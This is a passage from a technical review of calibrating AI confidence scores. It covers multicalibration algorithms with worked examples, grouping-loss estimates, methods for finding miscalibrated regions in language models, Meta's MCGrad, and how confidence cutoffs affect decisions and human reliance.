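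### Two rounds of correction

The basic algorithm works on cells, each containing all the cases in one group that have the same score. A cell's residual is its success rate minus that score.

1. Round all scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1, so that each cell has enough cases.
2. For every cell, multiply its share of all cases by its squared residual. Adding these products within a group gives the quantity that the tolerance limits.
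3. Stop if no group's total exceeds α. Otherwise, take the cell with the largest product and add its residual to the score of every case in it.
4. Round the scores again and return to step 2.

With α = 0.005, the example takes two rounds.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score: coding, familiar library | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Score: coding, unfamiliar library | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
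| Score: data analysis, unfamiliar library | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score: data analysis, familiar library | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total for coding group | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Total for unfamiliar-library group | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.178 |

The unfamiliar-library cell starts with the larger product, 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016, so the algorithm first lowers its scores to 0.5. This triples the coding group's total, because coding tasks with a familiar library still have a score of 0.7, while those with an unfamiliar library now have a score that is too low. In the second round, the algorithm raises the coding tasks still at 0.7 to 0.9. Both totals are then below the tolerance.

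Some errors remain but cancel within the unfamiliar-library group. At a score of 0.5, the agent succeeds at 60% of the coding tasks and 40% of the data-analysis tasks. With a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm would raise the coding scores to 0.6, which would expose the overconfidence on data analysis, and then lower the data-analysis scores to 0.4.

To score new tasks, the agent's developer has to save the shifts and apply them in their original order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains. For example, the first shift lowers the score of a new coding task with an unfamiliar library from 0.7 to 0.5. The second shift applies only to coding tasks at 0.7, so it doesn't change this task's score. In the reverse order, the score would rise to 0.9 and stay there.

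### Why the algorithm stops

Each shift improves the Brier score. Take a cell with a share w of all cases, a score v and a success rate u. The mean squared difference between score and outcome in the cell is

(v − u)² + u(1 − u).

Changing the score from v to u removes the first term, leaves the second unchanged and doesn't affect any case outside the cell. The overall Brier score therefore falls by w(u − v)². In the example, both shifts lower it by 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016.

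While the algorithm is running, some group has a total above α. If there are K possible scores, that group has at most K cells, so at least one of them contributes more than α ÷ K. Each shift therefore lowers the Brier score by more than α ÷ K, and since the Brier score can't go below zero, the shifts must end. With a starting Brier score of 0.21, 11 possible scores and α = 0.005, the algorithm makes at most 0.21 × 11 ÷ 0.005 = 462 shifts.

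This calculation ignores rounding, which can undo part of each improvement. Detommaso and colleagues account for rounding and give a bound of fewer than 4 ÷ α² rounds on a grid with about 1 ÷ α steps.

The proof applies to the data used to calculate the shifts. In a small cell, the residual may be mostly chance, and correcting it can make the scores worse on new tasks.

### Groups for language models

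Detommaso and colleagues made an early attempt to apply multicalibration to language models. They point out that a model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated overall. Earlier work on multicalibration mostly used data tables that list features such as age or sex, but a prompt has no such list.

They grouped prompts by representing each one's meaning as a vector and clustering the vectors. They also formed groups by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is about mathematics. The groups can overlap, but the system must be able to tell which ones a new prompt belongs to.

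The researchers tested four open models on six sets of questions. The starting score was the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. On the MMLU exam questions, the average gASCE across 16 topics was 0.091 before any correction. Ordinary recalibration, using a version of Platt scaling that ignored groups, reduced it to 0.027, and the best multicalibration method reduced it to 0.023. Multicalibration did better in all 16 topics, but ordinary recalibration achieved most of the improvement. The difference was larger in some topics, such as security, where gASCE fell from 0.149 to 0.038 with ordinary recalibration and to 0.024 with multicalibration.

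The basic algorithm overfitted. Its Brier score was worse than that of ordinary recalibration on all six sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it scored 0.305, compared with 0.204 for ordinary recalibration and 0.202 for the improved method. The improved method corrects all the scores in a group above or below a cutoff at once, so each correction uses more cases, and it stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer falls. Most of the improvement came from using more cases for each correction.

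#### Claims in biographies

Groups made a bigger difference in long texts. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two small open models write biographies of 8,541 people. The people's names came from the short answers to questions typed into Google or from the Wikipedia articles that accompany those questions. A language model split each biography into separate claims and checked them. Liu and Wu formed 77 overlapping groups from properties such as sex and from pairs of properties.

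For Llama 2 7B Chat, each claim's starting score was the share of repeated biographies that also contained it. After Platt scaling, the squared calibration error was 0.00022 overall but 0.058 in the worst group. Taking square roots gives typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 1.5 and 24 percentage points. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since the worst of 77 groups will look bad even if all are equally well calibrated.

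The best method overall, also one of the simplest, adds a term for each group to the regression used in Platt scaling, so the score depends on the claim's groups as well as the original confidence. This reduced the worst group's typical gap from 24 to 8 points and lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.143. Like the joint shifts in the coding example, the method guarantees only that each group's average is right, but in practice it also reduced the errors at individual scores.

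#### Groups based on reasoning

Confidence that is calibrated within a topic can still be too high for some answers and too low for others. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (October 2026), Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata studied answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, after multicalibrating its confidence by topic. Among 87 computer-security answers with confidence scores between 0.7 and 0.8, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. In 34 of them, the model's written reasoning had presented more than one answer as plausible. Mean confidence was almost the same for these 34 as for the other 53, but half of the 34 were correct, compared with 90.6% of the 53.

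The researchers therefore added groups based on ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, corrects an earlier claim or checks a step independently. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, answered these questions without seeing the original question or knowing whether the answer was correct. The table shows Brier scores on new questions from four benchmarks.

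| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled recalibration) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. On three benchmarks, the reasoning groups alone did almost as well as both kinds together. Calibration within topics stayed about the same on average. In the worst topic, it improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others.

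The corrections don't require a large model to read the reasoning. When Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions, the gains were smaller but still appeared on every benchmark. Counting simple features, such as the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words like "perhaps," also produced gains on every benchmark.

The method assumes only that features of the written reasoning help predict errors, so the reasoning doesn't have to show how the model reached its answer. The corrected scores aren't used to train the model, so they don't reward it for changing what it writes.

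Adding groups can make the result worse, because the algorithm makes the largest immediate improvement at each step. Fedorova and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of case. Types A, B and C have true chances of 1, 0 and 0.6, and their starting scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If A and B form the only group, the algorithm corrects both and leaves C at 0.2. If the evaluator adds a group containing all the cases, the best first step is to raise A and C to 0.8. All the cases then have the same score, and with a very loose tolerance of 0.2 the algorithm stops there. The final Brier score is 0.19 higher (worse) than without the extra group.

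A correction also depends on the cases used to fit it. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly, but only 21% of the PopQA questions. When the researchers fitted the correction to PopQA using both kinds of groups and then applied it to MMLU, the Brier score on MMLU worsened from 0.233 with no correction to 0.269.

### Multicalibration at Meta

Even listing the groups can be hard. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, report that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups mattered. Their method, MCGrad, therefore requires only features, such as a user's age and country, and searches for groups that those features can define.

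MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that combines many small sets of yes-or-no splits. The trees receive the original confidence score along with the features, so they can correct scores in a region such as "users over 60 with scores above 0.8". Because a correction may create new errors elsewhere, MCGrad feeds the corrected scores into another round. It stops when the loss on validation data no longer improves, and if the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original scores unchanged.

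Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 public datasets about subjects such as income and credit. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a large set of groups. MCGrad reduced this by 56.1% on average, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the original multicalibration algorithm. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the original algorithm. The original algorithm used that list as input, whereas MCGrad used only the features that define the groups.

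MCGrad was also fast enough for live use. With 1,000 groups, it added about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm. Meta has used it on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. In live comparisons on 27 models, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24.

In a separate evaluation of 120 production models, ECE fell in 86%, with a median reduction of 54%. But in the worst tenth, it rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and traced most of the problems to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. A coding agent that moves to a new kind of project faces a similar mismatch without anyone making a mistake. Tax and colleagues warn that their safeguards may not be enough when the data change, and they haven't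 tested MCGrad on text.

### Whether the extra correction is necessary

Ordinary training may already produce much of the calibration within groups that multicalibration algorithms are designed to achieve. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran these algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. On the tabular data, the algorithms did not reduce the worst group's calibration error for simple neural networks. Training a network to minimize prediction error already favors correcting its predictions for any group it can distinguish, since doing so lowers that error.

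Hansen and colleagues also found that the algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and that Platt scaling or isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well with much less computation. Multicalibration also needs data that could have been used to train the model. In one standard analysis, halving the permitted error requires 16 times as many cases. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) also notes that achieving the guarantee takes a lot of data and computation.

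Tax and colleagues reply that, in their tests, isotonic regression performed far worse than MCGrad, and that MCGrad usually improved predictions as well as calibration. But their public tests started from logistic regression, a simple model that can leave more group errors to correct than a neural network. The results on Meta's live models are stronger evidence, because those models were more flexible and had already gone through Platt scaling.

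The objection is also weaker for language models. Hansen and colleagues themselves found that multicalibration can help large language and image models, as well as models that start out poorly calibrated. A language model's stated confidence, or the probability it gives to "True," usually doesn't come from training on the outcomes of the tasks in question, so there is less reason to expect it to be right in every group. Even so, ordinary recalibration and multicalibration differed little on MMLU, so a developer should try ordinary recalibration first and compare the two on new data.

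A company that relies on another firm's language model may be unable to retrain it, so using past outcomes for correction takes no data away from training. But if the company trains its own predictor of success, it must decide whether to train on all the outcomes or set some aside for a later correction. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) repeats the finding that, on some tasks, training for ordinary calibration on all the data gives better multicalibration than setting some aside. It attributes part of the difficulty to the rounding that existing algorithms repeat at every step.

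Using data that is easier to collect may also reduce the work of calibrating across many groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies whether weak labels, which give only indirect or incomplete information about the outcome, can replace a separate set of fully checked cases. On simulated data, the estimation error shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, so quadrupling the cases halved it. For a coding agent, a weak label might be whether the user kept a patch, which is much easier to record than whether the patch was correct.

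### Groups outside the collection

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups in the collection. In the earlier example, 200 data-analysis tasks with familiar libraries belong to neither group, so no shift changes their scores. Suppose half of them involve a new database system and succeed 45% of the time, while the rest succeed 95% of the time. The agent is overconfident by 0.25 on the tasks with the new database, however small the tolerance. Adding a group that contains all 1,000 tasks wouldn't help once the other scores are correct, because the errors on the two halves cancel, with an average success rate of 70% across the 200 tasks.

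The evaluator would need a group for the new database and results from enough tasks that use it. But the evaluator can't cover every possible group. Hansen and colleagues point out that for nearly any imperfect predictor, someone can construct a group on which it fails, such as all the cases it gets wrong. Nobody can identify that group before the outcomes are known, and calibrating on it could require a perfect predictor.

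## Finding miscalibrated regions that nobody named in advance

New situations are seldom labeled as new. When a user asks a coding agent to change a database, the request doesn't indicate that the agent has never used that database, and the evaluator may not have thought to record it. The cases where confidence is wrong may not fit any topic category either. An evaluator can instead search past results for regions, meaning sets of similar inputs, where confidence is consistently too high or too low. The search uses only each case's input, confidence score and outcome.

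### Splitting cases that have the same confidence

Grouping loss, the error that arises because cases with the same score have different true chances of success, depends on chances that nobody can observe. Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed that an evaluator can still calculate a minimum for it. Suppose an agent gives 0.7 to a set of tasks and succeeds at 70% of them. The evaluator splits the tasks into two equal regions and finds success rates of 0.6 and 0.8. For any such split,

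variance of true chances = variance between regions + average variance within regions.

The variance between regions is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within them is unknown but can't be negative, so the grouping loss at this score is at least 0.01.

The minimum is only useful if the regions separate cases with different chances of success. The researchers find such regions by fitting a decision tree to the network's internal representation of each input. They use one half of the data to choose the regions and the other half to measure success rates.

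The method estimates and subtracts two effects that would otherwise make the estimated grouping loss too high. The first is luck, which alone makes success rates differ. Two regions of 30 tasks each, all with a true chance of success of 0.7, would show a grouping loss of 0.0035 on average. The second is binning, because success rates will vary within a bin that contains scores of both 0.6 and 0.8, even if every score is right.

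In their tests on unusual depictions of familiar objects, ConvNeXt Tiny was initially better calibrated than ViT B-16, a network with similar accuracy, but had a higher estimated grouping loss. ConvNeXt had a calibration loss of 0.017 and a grouping loss of at least 0.036, while ViT had a calibration loss of 0.044 and a grouping loss of at least 0.019. Isotonic regression removed the calibration loss from both but left grouping losses of at least 0.039 and 0.021, respectively.

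The same difference between familiar and novel cases appeared in text. BART, a 2019 language model, judged whether questions belonged to a given topic. The estimated minimum was 0.000 on the five topics used in its training and 0.015 on five others.

Pooling different kinds of novelty can hide the problem again. For the largest ConvNeXt network, the minimum was 0.030 on photographs with simulated snow, but 0.016 on a mixture of 19 kinds of corruption. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that errors from different corruptions partly cancel out.

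The estimate can also show whether recalibration is enough for a particular decision. If every task with a calibrated score c had a true chance above some lower cutoff t, the variance of those chances could be at most (1 − c)(c − t). If the grouping loss is larger than that, some of the tasks must fall below the cutoff. In later work, Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this to calculate the minimum amount by which relying on the score must make decisions worse. The coding agent that gives every task 0.8 has a grouping loss of 0.03. With a cutoff of 0.7, the limit is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the agent must be attempting some tasks that it should decline. With a cutoff of 0.4, the limit is 0.08 and the grouping loss may do no harm.

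### Questions about people, companies and songs

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They tested open models from the Llama and Mistral families on questions from YAGO, a database of facts, with about 10,000 questions each on birth years, company founders and composers. The confidence scores came either from the model's own statement or from agreement among its repeated answers.

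For Mistral 7B, agreement-based confidence in birth years was close to calibrated overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. An evaluator could have chosen to check nationality in advance. The decision tree found more varied regions without using nationality or any other feature named in advance, including underconfident regions that the named groups didn't reveal.

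Chen and colleagues then fitted a separate isotonic regression in each of eight regions. The table shows results for the questions about composers. The figures are Brier scores as Kull and Flach define them, which doubles every value.

| Model and confidence signal | Brier score: original | One correction | By region | Minimum grouping loss: original | One correction | By region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
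| Mistral 7B, stated | 1.285 | 0.341 | 0.266 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| Llama 7B, agreement | 0.587 | 0.339 | 0.271 | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.009 |
| Mistral 7B, agreement | 0.242 | 0.203 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 |

A single correction greatly improved the Brier score but nearly doubled Llama's estimated grouping loss. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that recalibration can increase grouping loss when it merges different scores. If isotonic regression merged equal numbers of cases with scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and both scores had been right, the merge would add 0.01 to the grouping loss at the merged score.

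Correcting each region separately didn't always help. On two sets of open-ended questions, one about common misconceptions and one about medicine, it gave a worse Brier score than a single correction (0.414 compared with 0.389, and 0.326 compared with 0.296). The single correction had already left an estimated grouping loss of zero on both sets, so there was little to gain from fitting eight corrections, and doing so more than doubled the calibration loss.

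### The miscalibration field

A minimum for grouping loss shows how much error a score hides, but an evaluator also needs to know where the error lies and in which direction. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, start from the residual of each case:

residual = outcome − confidence.

If an agent reports 0.8 confidence on a task, the residual is 0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure. The miscalibration field is the expected residual at each input, which equals the true chance of success minus the confidence score. It has the opposite sign to the confidence gap, so negative values mean overconfidence. For the coding agent that always reports 0.8, the field is +0.1 on familiar tasks and −0.3 on novel ones.

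A single residual reveals little because it depends on luck, so the method averages over neighbors, giving closer ones more weight:

estimate at x = Σ wᵢ × residualᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−(distance from x to case i)² ÷ σ²).

Suppose a task has three neighbors, each with a confidence of 0.8. The nearest failed and has a weight of 1, the second succeeded and has a weight of 0.6, and the third failed and has a weight of 0.4. The estimate is (−0.8 + 0.12 − 0.32) ÷ 2 = −0.5, which suggests strong overconfidence. In practice, an estimate needs many more neighbors.

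The result depends on what counts as close. A language model's internal representation tends to put texts on similar subjects together, but the model may be overconfident on some of them and underconfident on others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a small network to rearrange the inputs so that cases with similar errors become neighbors. Its objective is to maximize

average of (estimate at each training case)².

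If every neighborhood contains the coding agent's familiar and novel tasks in their usual three-to-one ratio, the residuals cancel and the objective is zero. If the network separates the two kinds of task, the objective rises to 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03, which equals the agent's grouping loss. In general, real structure can raise the objective no higher than the calibration loss plus the grouping loss.

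The network could cheat by moving every training case far from all the others. Each estimate would then be that case's own residual, and the objective would reach 0.16, the agent's whole Brier score, luck included. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty:

λ × average of max(0, 20 − total weight of neighbors)².

An isolated case has only itself as a neighbor and a total weight of 1, so its penalty is large. When the true chance is 0.5, averaging over 20 equally weighted cases reduces the typical error due to luck from 0.5 to 0.11. The researchers add the estimated field to the confidence scores of separate validation cases and choose the λ and width σ that give the lowest Brier score.

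The first test of the method used 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters. At a confidence of 0.5, the true chance was 0.27 in one cluster, 0.50 in another and 0.73 in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect because the errors canceled out. The method wasn't given the clusters or the true chances, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field. In further tests, the errors rose and fell in waves across the input space, and the method recovered them least accurately when the waves were both weak and closely spaced. A network trained to predict each residual directly did much worse on closely spaced waves, even when the errors were large.

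### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied 12 open base language models, without fine-tuning, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the four benchmarks, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, consist of multiple-choice exam questions. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two responses a person preferred.

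The researchers called a region of the held-out test cases overconfident if the estimated field was below −0.05 and underconfident if it was above +0.05. They measured calibration error with smooth ECE, which averages over cases with similar confidence instead of using bins. The worst-region gap is the smooth ECE in the worse of the two regions minus its value over all test cases. This gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations.

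| Benchmark | Models with a gap of at least 0.06 | Largest gap | Model with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 0.13 | Qwen3 8B |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 0.12 | Llama 3.2 3B |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 0.08 | Llama 3.2 1B |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.11 | Gemma 3 1B |

Hidden regions were therefore common but far from universal. On MedMCQA, for example, the gap was close to zero for every Qwen and Gemma model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worst region contained 41% of test cases on average across the 18 combinations, but the individual sizes they list average about 26%. By either figure, most of these regions were large. The exception was Gemma's region on MMLU-Pro, which contained about eight of roughly 1,200 test questions (0.7%).

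The labels "overconfident" and "underconfident" can mislead on HH-RLHF, because the score there is the probability that the person preferred the first response. In an overconfident region, the model gives the first response too high a probability, so the region may include cases where the model correctly chose the second response but was not sure enough of it.

Existing categories did not reveal the same regions. For Qwen3 8B, HH-RLHF's own split into helpfulness and harmlessness questions missed much of the error that the learned regions exposed. On MMLU-Pro, each learned region mixed several subjects. The model's original representation led to a region with worse calibration than the overall figure in 58% of the 48 combinations, compared with 80% for the learned representation.

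In several families, the estimated field varied more in larger models, possibly because models improve faster in some areas than in others as they grow. But the pattern was not consistent. From the smallest model to the largest, the worst-region gap on HH-RLHF rose from 0.08 to 0.10 to 0.13 across the three Qwen models, but went from 0.01 to 0.11 to 0.00 across the three Llama models. The study included no model above 14 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the trend continues in the much larger commercial systems.

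### Correcting confidence region by region

The estimated field can also correct the scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar change a confidence score c as follows:

- if the field is negative, new score = c − c × tanh(α × |field|)
- if the field is positive, new score = c + (1 − c) × tanh(α × field)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1, which keeps the new score between 0 and 1. The parameter α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, a novel task with a score of 0.8 and a field of −0.3 would get a new score of 0.57.

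Across the 12 models, isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration overall but often worsened it on cases that had been well calibrated. The local correction reduced error in overconfident and underconfident regions without harming the well-calibrated cases. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where the field varied most. However, this comparison favors the local method because the same estimated field defines the regions and supplies the correction. Results in groups chosen independently would be stronger evidence.

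A case's neighbors are sometimes a worse guide than the original score. In *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, Wang, Yu and Ming (2026) simulated data in which each case's true chance of success was known. They checked two estimates against it: a network's probability and the success rate among the case's 50 nearest neighbors. For cases with a true chance between 0.35 and 0.65, the neighbors were closer, with an average error of 0.097 compared with the network's 0.107. Over all cases, the network was closer, with an error of 0.094 compared with 0.106. Wang and colleagues therefore start from a score that has already had ordinary recalibration and move it only part of the way toward the local success rate.

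Averaging over similar inputs can also mix cases with very different confidence scores, so overconfidence in some may cancel underconfidence in others. An earlier measure in *Local Calibration* (2021) counts cases as neighbors only if both their inputs and their scores are similar. This reduces cancellation but leaves fewer cases to average.

### Regions that appear by chance

Searching for miscalibrated regions produces more false alarms because it involves testing many more groups. With 20 yes-or-no features, an evaluator can form 40 groups from single features and 760 from pairs. About 40 of these 800 groups would fail a test at the 5% level even if the agent were calibrated in all of them. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that small samples make this worse, because most groups contain few cases.

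Testing on held-out data is the basic protection against false discoveries. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups in which a classifier performs unusually well or badly, searches one part of the data and tests what it finds on another. It compares each group with 1,000 random sets of the same size and balance of outcomes, then corrects for the number of groups tested. According to work cited in *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021), even these steps can't remove every false discovery, since some random subsets will always show large effects.

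Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used held-out test cases throughout. For six of the 48 combinations, they also shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data, but not in the test data, and repeated the entire search 20 times. Shuffling breaks the link between inputs and success.

| Benchmark and model | Worst-region gap, real outcomes | Average gap, shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3 14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
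| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3 3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3 8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real gap was well above the shuffled one in all six cases, so chance is a poor explanation for these results. The shuffled gaps may not be entirely due to chance either, because shuffling leaves the confidence scores in place. The method can still learn to separate high scores from low ones, and that split may pick up real miscalibration. But the researchers chose these six combinations because they had already shown moderate or large variation, and the check doesn't cover the other 42.

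Repeating the search with different random starting points gave similar maps, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98. The runs agreed on whether confidence was too high or too low in 79% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The method is therefore more reliable for finding broad regions than for deciding whether confidence is too high in a single case.

The researchers also resampled the test cases while keeping the regions fixed. For Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF, the 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.116 to 0.148. These intervals leave out the uncertainty from learning the regions, and they can look too precise. The interval for Gemma's region of about eight questions ran from 0.069 to 0.148, although the success rate on eight questions could easily be off by 0.15 or more.

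All of these checks used test cases drawn at random from the same benchmark as the training cases. They are evidence that the regions are real on that mix of questions, but they don't test whether a region found on one benchmark would still be miscalibrated on another.

### Regions the search cannot reach

The 12-model study covered only base models, whose scores spread over a wider range and make regions easier to study. Most people, however, use fine-tuned assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, with or without the usual chat format. Chen and colleagues also found hidden regions in fine-tuned models, but those models are several generations old.

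The field also requires outcomes that are simply right or wrong. That suits an agent's run, which either reaches its goal or doesn't, but not a long report that is partly correct. An agent's developer would need a lot of data. The smallest benchmark in the study had about 12,000 questions, while a company may have records of only a few hundred runs. Because the method uses a model's internal representation, a company that can't access the internals of its supplier's model would need a substitute, such as a separate model that represents each task as a vector.

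A region that the search finds has no name, so someone has to read its cases to learn what they have in common. If they involve a new database system, the evaluator can add that group to the list for multicalibration and test it on new tasks.

If the agent has never attempted a task with that database, the search has no results from such tasks to examine. The formula still produces an estimate, because it divides by the total weight of the neighbors, however small that is. A task far from all earlier ones therefore gets an estimate based on the least distant cases. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the total weight with each estimate and discarding estimates whose total weight is too low. This won't catch every such task, since the learned representation may place an unfamiliar task close to familiar ones.

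## Acting on confidence, and what can be guaranteed in new situations

An agent that has never used a database must still decide whether to attempt a task that involves it. The decision depends on the chance of success and on what success and failure are worth. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure costs 3 and declining earns nothing. If the chance of success is p, attempting the task earns on average

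p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3,

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. In general, if a success earns G and a failure costs L, the agent should act when

p > L ÷ (G + L).

Handing the task over may also have value. If a person would earn 0.4 on it after accounting for their time, the agent should act only if 4p − 3 is more than 0.4, which raises the cutoff for p to 0.85. Lin and colleagues make the related point that someone supervising an agent during a run needs to know whether stepping in would change the outcome, as well as how likely the run is to fail.

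The rule uses the true chance of success, but the agent has only its confidence score. The coding agent that gives 0.8 to all 750 familiar and 250 novel tasks is always above the cutoff of 0.75, so it attempts everything and earns 800 − 3 × 200 = 200. It would have earned 675 − 3 × 75 = 450 by attempting only the familiar tasks, because it loses 250 on the novel ones. Nobody would notice this loss from the total, because a confidence of 0.8 implies average earnings of 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2 per task, which is also 200 for the thousand.

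The damage depends on the cost of failure.

| Cost of a failure | Cutoff | Earnings from all tasks | Earnings from familiar tasks only | What the agent does at 0.8 | Shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 700 | 637.5 | Attempts all | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 200 | 450 | Attempts all | 250 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −200 | 300 | Declines all | 300 |
| 12 | 0.92 | −1,600 | −225 | Declines all | 0 |

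For any penalty for failure between 1 and 9, the best policy is to attempt only the familiar tasks. An agent that uses a shared score of 0.8 can't follow this policy, because it wrongly attempts the novel tasks when the penalty is below 4 and wrongly declines the familiar ones when it is above 4. Underconfidence on familiar work can therefore be as harmful as overconfidence on novel work.

### One cutoff for different groups

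Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is above a cutoff. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested it on five image and text datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer. For example, many patients with fluid around the lung have a chest tube, so a model may learn to recognize the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

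Raising the cutoff improved average accuracy on all five collections, but some groups gained much more than others. In MultiNLI, a model judges how two sentences are related, and negation words are the misleading clue. When the model answered only the half of all cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 points. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the cutoff rose, because the model's most confident answers there were the most likely to be wrong.

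Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which equals the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of its confidence if the answer is wrong. Confidence here starts at 0 for a pure guess and has no upper limit. A confidence cutoff of 1 keeps right answers with margins above 1 and wrong answers with margins below −1. If the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff has these effects:

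| Average margin in group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% |

The first two groups both improve, but the difference between them grows from 24 to 27 points. In the third group, the cutoff removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate in every group, abstaining helped all the groups. That training requires someone to label the groups in advance.

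Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a model on a mix of familiar and novel questions. The model was trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from another source, such as news articles. The model was overconfident on the new source, so a single confidence cutoff for both sources let through too many wrong answers on the new one. To keep 80% of its answers correct, the model could answer only 48% of the questions.

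Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate predictor of the model's errors on results from SQuAD and from a third source that was not in the test. With this predictor, the model could answer 56% of questions, compared with 54% when the predictor was trained on SQuAD results alone. Perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have raised the share to 75%. Training on results from one unfamiliar source therefore helped only slightly with another.

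The models in both studies are very old by current standards, but the problem doesn't depend on their age. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) divides the difference between a real abstaining system and a perfect one into five sources of error, and shows that calibration alone can't correct a bad ranking. Rabanser also shows that someone can manipulate a model's confidence to hide its errors or deny service to certain users, while its accuracy stays high.

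### How people respond to miscalibrated scores

Often a person decides whether to rely on the agent, and miscalibrated scores mislead people too. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI system's suggestion and its confidence, and gave a final answer. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant's group.

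| Average confidence | Rate of adopting the advice | Gain in participants' accuracy | Participants who recognized the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

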